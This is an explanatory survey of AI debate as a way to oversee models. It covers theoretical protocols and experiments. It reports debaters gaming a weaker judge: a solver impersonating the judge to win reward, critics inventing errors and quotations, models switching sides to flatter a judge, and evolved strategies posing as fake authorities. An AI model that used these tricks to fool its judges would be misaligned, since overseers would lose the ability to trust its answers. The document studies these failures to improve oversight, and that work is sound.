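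Writing out the full argument may also be impossible. A model might solve a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which would take another 1,000 steps to explain to a person, so the full argument would have a million steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) considers a shortcut in which Alice writes down her 1,000 steps, Bob picks one, and Alice explains only that one. This takes 2,000 steps, but it brings back the original problem, because Bob may not know which of the 1,000 steps is wrong.

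The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. In the example about factors, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice where the factors are. If the copy claims to know, Bob can expose any wrong answer. But this doesn't work in general, because for some hard problems there is no efficient way to make up realistic examples with known answers.

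### Giving probabilities instead of finding the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns each a probability. Alice then chooses one, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and divides that subclaim further. She gains if Bob's next estimates, or the human judgement at the end, differ from his earlier probability in the direction she predicted.

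Suppose Alice's argument has eight subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob rejects the conclusion and gives each subclaim a 7/8 chance of being true. Alice can't expect to gain by calling any of these probabilities too high or too low, so obfuscation doesn't help her.

But a dishonest Bob can use the same tactic against a true argument, by claiming that one of its eight steps is probably wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρε chance of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. An argument that needs all eight subclaims to be true has a ρ of 8. If a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of the studies support it, ρ is about 4, even with hundreds of studies.

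If an honest Alice can answer every subquestion and find a stable way of dividing the problem, she can earn at least a fixed minimum, whatever Bob does. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, so when she finally catches Bob in an inconsistency, she makes up for her earlier losses. A dishonest Alice earns less on average if Bob gives probabilities that she can't tell from the truth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that such a Bob exists and needs only a limited amount of computing power beyond Alice's. The limit grows quickly with the number of subclaims, q, because it includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is over a billion for ten subclaims. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that uses the true answers, so nobody could run it, and a developer would have to hope that training finds him.

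The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice could still be wrong on a small share of them, which leaves some room for a selectively honest debater. The paper's original version also had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of stability.

### Choosing what to check at random

A later paper by some of the same researchers, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), presents a simpler protocol that needs the same kind of stable argument. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob wins at once if he shows that her argument is too sensitive to mistakes. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, and Alice has to defend it in the same way.

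Suppose Alice claims that most of the 99 papers on a subject support a conclusion, and lists 66 that she says do. If her claim is false, at most 49 papers support the conclusion, so at least 17 of the 66 do not. Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those at random. If Alice had listed only 50 papers, a single one that didn't support the conclusion could overturn her majority, and Bob's chance of picking it might be only one in 50. With a limit of 4 on ρ, Alice would lose immediately for making such a fragile argument.

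The limit applies to fractional block sensitivity, which Li and colleagues showed equals the stability number ρ. If the conclusion is false, the best chance Bob can guarantee himself of picking a false subclaim is 1/ρ. He can use the structure of the argument to calculate how to choose, without knowing whether any of the subclaims are true, though Alice still has to know whether each one is.

If the debate continues for d levels before a person judges the last claim, Bob catches a dishonest Alice with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, this lower bound is one in 1,024. An honest Alice never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject Alice the first time she loses. About 4,700 repetitions would catch a dishonest Alice 99% of the time. If each claim had 99 subclaims, a judge who checked everything would have to judge about 9.5 billion claims.

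If a developer rewarded every debate separately, an honest Alice would win about 0.1% more often than a dishonest one, and would need about 700 rounds to double her relative share. Rewarding Alice only if she survived all 4,700 debates would give honesty a much larger advantage. But the proof assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejected a true claim once in 1,000 debates, an honest Alice would have a 99% chance of losing at least one of the 4,700. The developer would then have to compare how often honest and dishonest Alices lose, which would take many more debates.

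Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking for judgements. Such protocols therefore still can't handle arguments that fail if any one of their many steps is wrong, such as long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software check the mathematical parts and using debate for the rest.

### Why training may not reach an honest equilibrium

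The protocols differ in how strong a reason they give debaters to be honest.

| Protocol | What honest debaters need | Questions covered | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited computing power | Anything in PSPACE | Honesty if both play perfectly |
| Doubly-efficient debate (2023) | Enough power to write out or check the whole argument | Those with a full argument that people could check | The honest side always wins, or wins at least 60% of the time if judges are noisy |
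| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Alice answers every subquestion, and Bob gives probabilities that she can't tell from the truth | Those with a stable argument | Alice is right on nearly all questions if Bob responds as well as possible to whatever she does |
| Sensitivity-based debate (2026) | Alice answers every subquestion, and Bob analyses the structure of her argument | Those with a stable argument | An honest Alice always wins, and repetition catches a dishonest one |

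Honesty is a dominant strategy if no other strategy does better, whatever the opponent does. If Alice always wins by being honest, she has nothing to gain from lying, even against a careless Bob. In an equilibrium, honesty only has to be the best response to the opponent's equilibrium strategy. Opponents during training may play very differently, so training may never reach that equilibrium.

Suppose Alice's argument has two halves, and Bob has time to check only one. If Alice is honest, she wins only 60% of the time, because the judge sometimes makes mistakes. If she lies in one half, she loses if Bob checks that half and wins if he checks the other.

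| Alice's win rate | Bob checks the first half | Bob checks the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60% | 60% |
| Lies in the first half | 0% | 100% |
| Lies in the second half | 100% | 0% |

If Bob checks each half equally often, lying wins 50% of the time and honesty wins 60%. Alice is honest in every equilibrium of this game. But suppose a developer trains Alice to do as well as possible against the current Bob, then trains Bob against the new Alice, and so on. If Bob starts by checking the first half, Alice learns to lie in the second. Bob switches to checking the second half, Alice moves her lie to the first, and the cycle repeats forever. Alice never becomes honest, because at each step some lie wins 100% of the time against the current Bob.

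Training Alice against a pool of earlier Bobs breaks this cycle. About half of the Bobs check one half and the rest check the other, so either lie wins only about 50% of the time and honesty becomes her best strategy. Another solution is to change Alice in small steps and let Bob adapt fully after each one. Lies then alternately succeed and fail, and honesty does better on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice in prover-estimator debate.

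Even if Alice becomes honest, she may not stay that way. Bob's choice of which half to check no longer affects how often he wins, so nothing in his training keeps his checks balanced. If he drifts toward checking the first half more than 60% of the time, lying in the second half beats honesty again. Irving and colleagues describe this danger in debate, where both models might learn to be honest, forget how to point out lies, and then lose to a model that starts lying again. They suggest keeping a pool of past opponents, but say this isn't guaranteed to work.

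Debaters also have to try honest arguments before training can reward them. In the equation for the share of honest debaters, a population that starts with no honest debaters never gains any, however large h is. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore lists exploration guarantees among debate's requirements, along with good human judgements and a solution to obfuscated arguments.

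## Adversarial debate in experiments

Honest debaters take over if their win rate, h, is above ½ and vanish if it is below ½. Few experiments measure h directly. In most experiments, researchers instead tell one model to defend the correct answer and another, often a copy of it, to defend a wrong one. They then count how often the judge picks the correct answer, which is both the judge's accuracy and the true side's win rate.

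### The true side and the honest debater

A debater told to defend the correct answer is not necessarily honest. It may not believe the answer, and it may invent evidence for it.

Suppose one debater never invents evidence, while a rival does so whenever it helps. They debate many questions and take turns defending the correct answer. The scrupulous debater wins 75% of the time when it defends the correct answer, but only 15% when it defends the wrong one, because the rival wins the other 85%. The correct answer therefore wins 80% of the debates overall, but the scrupulous debater wins only 45%. A developer who repeatedly copied the debater with more wins would gradually eliminate the scrupulous one.

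When debaters swap sides, each argues for the correct answer half the time, so selection can act only on how persuasively they argue. Selection can favor honesty about the answer only if debaters choose their own answers, as Irving and colleagues proposed. A high win rate for the correct side is still encouraging, because it suggests that a debater free to choose would usually do best by picking the correct answer.

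### Debates about a hidden text

Early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long stories. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people play both roles. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. Debate did not help in the same way when GPT-4 did the arguing.

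Akbir Khan and colleagues had more success with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their debaters drafted several arguments and used the most persuasive one. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. With a single adviser, they became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive, but Michael pointed out in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that the AI judge had chosen the adviser's answer about 90% of the time.

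Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, went further and trained the debaters on debates against themselves, and also trained the judge to give calibrated probabilities. The judge became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, and debate was the only method they tested where this improvement was significant. In earlier, preliminary experiments, NYU's Alignment Research Group had seen the same improvement in comparison set-ups without debate's distinctive features, so the evidence that having an opponent matters is not entirely consistent.

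Hiding a text from the judge is an easy way to give debaters an advantage, but future AI systems are likely to have better skills than their judges as well as more information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, therefore added questions in mathematics, programming, logic and image interpretation, with judges weaker than the debaters. On questions without a hidden text, debate did not consistently do better than the judge answering alone.

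### Debates in which everyone sees the same evidence

Later work suggests why the results were mixed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose solutions to programming and logic problems and another criticize them. The criticism helped the judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals did not change the verdict.

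*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human and AI judges on little-known science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three short turns each, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Both had to stick to a fixed line of reasoning, because the researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift toward the same position.

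Each human judge picked a statement, read one debate and picked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). When Carro and colleagues asked about a related statement after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. This rise was not statistically significant, though they describe it as a benefit that carries over to related topics.

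AI judges often knew the answer already. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop just short of statistical significance. In most other AI settings, debate brought no gain comparable to the one for people.

### How far above one half?

The table compares these win rates with the threshold of ½. In all of these experiments, the researchers assigned the sides.

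| Experiment | Evidence | Judge | Debaters | Judge right without debate | True side won | Above ½ by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden text | People | People | — | 84% | 34 points |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden text | People | Models using their most persuasive draft | 60% | 88% | 38 points |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden text | Language models | Models using their most persuasive draft | 48% | 76% | 26 points |
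| Carro and colleagues | Open knowledge | People without expertise | Untrained models | 41% | 58% | 8 points |
| Carro and colleagues | Open knowledge | GPT-5.2 | Untrained models | 85% | 90% | 40 points |
| Carro and colleagues | Open knowledge | Claude Sonnet 4 | Untrained models | 85% | 79% | 29 points |

Every figure is above ½, but the one for people without expertise may be above it only by chance. The reported percentages are consistent with 53 correct answers out of 92, which gives a margin of error of about ten points either way. Debate clearly helped these judges, but it is uncertain whether the true side wins often enough for honest debaters to spread.

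Claude Sonnet 4 is the opposite case. The true side won comfortably, yet the judge would probably have done better without the debate. A high win rate doesn't show that arguing brings out the truth, because the judge may have already known the answer. Judges who start out ignorant or mistaken are a better test of whether it does.

The averages also don't rule out an advantage for a debater that is selectively honest. If GPT-5.2 always made its mistakes on the same 10% of questions, a debater that lied only on those questions would win five percentage points more often than one that was always honest.

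Researchers can calculate these win rates only because they know the answers, but debate is mainly meant for supervising models on questions nobody can easily check. The rates also describe debaters that had little or no chance to adapt to the judge. Many rounds of selection could raise or lower h, for example by teaching debaters which tricks fool the judge.

### Arguing against one's own beliefs

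An earlier experiment came closer to measuring honesty by finding out what the debaters believed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion. They kept 145 questions that each model answered consistently when the wording changed. The models then debated one another, sometimes for the side they believed and sometimes against it, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates.

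All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whoever was defending it. If the judge tended to share the debaters' opinions, the debaters would win more often on the side they believed even if they argued both sides equally well. The questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment could not measure the judge's accuracy.

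The researchers also had GPT-5 compare individual arguments that the same model made for and against what it believed. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers suggest that insincere arguments may be more elaborate, as people's lies often are. It may also be that the side a model rejects is usually harder to defend, so the model has to work harder. Either way, a developer who rewarded arguments for these qualities, rather than for winning, could favour insincerity.

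Before some debates, the models could choose which side to defend. When they read a description of a judge who disagreed with them, they often switched to the judge's side. Without such a description, they rarely abandoned their own view. This behavior is much like selective honesty, and it required no training, only an instruction to win and a description of the judge.

Skill also mattered a great deal. With sides swapped for fairness, OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 80% of debates, an advantage as large as many in the table. When the debaters took turns speaking, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. An honest debater could therefore lose to a dishonest one because it was less skilled or spoke first.

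### Selecting strategies for persuasion

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, ran selection on debaters' instructions for 20 generations. They started with 35 short instructions, five in each of seven families such as logic, flattery, emotional appeal and deception. In each generation, copies of one model followed the current instructions in debates about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The researchers then dropped the worse half of each family and had a language model write new variants of the rest.

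They gave each instruction an Elo score, a measure of strength based on wins and losses that is also used in chess. The deception family began with instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data", rated between 332 and 485. Those two had disappeared by the fifth generation. The researchers' examples from the twentieth generation all told the debater to pose as a leading authority, usually one backed by a broad consensus, and were rated between 614 and 663. Logical strategies led for most of one run with a small model, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations.

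This selection rule did not favour the truth, because every strategy defended both the right and the wrong answer in each match and could gain only by being more persuasive than its rivals. The judge also could not check a debater's credentials.

Even so, judges were more accurate when debaters used higher-rated strategies, with a correlation of 0.89 in a test with a small model and ten questions. Part of this may come from a family of strategies that Reedi and colleagues bred to argue badly, since incoherent arguments both lose debates and confuse judges. They also measured accuracy with both debaters using the same strategy. A judge may ignore credentials and compare evidence when both debaters claim to be experts, but might not when a fake expert faces an honest debater.

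The researchers compared selecting debaters for persuasion with selecting pairs of debaters for helping the judge find the right answer. With three training questions and the smallest model, the judge's accuracy on new questions dropped by 11.7 percentage points after selection for accuracy but rose by 2.3 points after selection for persuasion. This difference is not very surprising, because selection for persuasion never used the correct answers and so could not overfit to them. With 100 training questions, the differences were much smaller, and for the medium-sized model they favored selection for accuracy.

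### Training a solver against a critic

The most direct test of debate as a training method is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model attempted hard mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether its answers were correct. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the share of verdicts against the solver. The judge stayed fixed throughout and had no access to the correct answers.

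Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Less than a third of the way through training, it was impersonating the judge or an opponent in about 90% of its solutions. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver kept its accuracy.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
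| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain in peak accuracy is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate its certainty. The lasting accuracy matters more in practice, because a developer without the correct answers would not know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

The result depended on tight limits on the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge was biased toward long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they could stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. They also describe a concurrent experiment on easier problems, in which solvers became more accurate while critics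 learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections.

A weaker judge needed more debate. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict, critics bluffed and invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought the judge's accuracy nearly back to that of a judge that could reason but saw no reply. However, the replies relied heavily on capital letters and accusations.

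The researchers also checked for the cycles that can arise in theory. They matched solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training and saw no clear cycling. Each comparison covered only a small part of the training run, so they could have missed a slow cycle.

### Whether the critic has to learn

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same question without training a model. The group generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution. It then simulated selection by picking the solution the judge rated highest from a random handful. It simulated a stronger critic in the same way, by picking the most damaging criticism from a random handful. The 28 problems covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

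On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic reversed this effect. Selecting the most damaging criticisms gave no detectable benefit beyond that of an ordinary critic. If this holds, developers could use an ordinary critic, which costs less to run and is under less pressure to learn tricks.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary experiments, where critics that did not learn alongside the solver were no better than no critic, and sometimes worse. The two results may be compatible, because picking the best of 20 solutions is a mild form of selection, whereas a solver that trains for a long time can discover what a fixed critic always misses. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that stronger critics may matter only under more selection pressure, but neither group has tested this explanation directly.

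Models can also fail to learn the debate game at all. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. The model that divided up the claims hardly changed during training, its subclaims often had little to do with the original claim, and in a sample debate the other model's probabilities stayed near 50%. Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives do not carry over to actual training, but these models' failure to learn the game is weak evidence of how capable players would behave in it.

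### Training away honest and dishonest instructions

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether debaters still follow their instructions after training. They told some critics to act as an "Honest Broker", who confirms correct solutions and objects only to mistakes that change the answer. Early in training, these critics often conceded. By the end they rarely did, and they raised the same petty objections as critics told to find the strongest case against the solver.

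This happens because the reward gives an honest critic no credit for agreeing with a correct solution. If the solver is right 75% of the time and the judge errs only when an unfair objection fools it, a critic that concedes every correct solution wins 25% of debates. A critic that also objects unfairly to correct solutions wins 32.5% if those objections fool the judge one time in ten. The game therefore selects against honest critics whenever unfair objections sometimes work.

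The effect of instructions to give wrong answers also wore off with training. Solvers with these instructions were much less accurate at first but eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as solvers with ordinary instructions, because correct answers were easier to defend. This is mildly reassuring, but an instruction is easy to unlearn, and a model with a deeper tendency to deceive might keep it. Kenton and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

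The solver could become more accurate without an honest critic. With the weakened judge, critics that were told to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training, yet the solver's accuracy improved about as much as it did with ordinary critics. A developer who planned to use only the solver might accept this. But the solver and the critic were the same model with different prompts, so the training that made it better at mathematics also taught it to invent errors.
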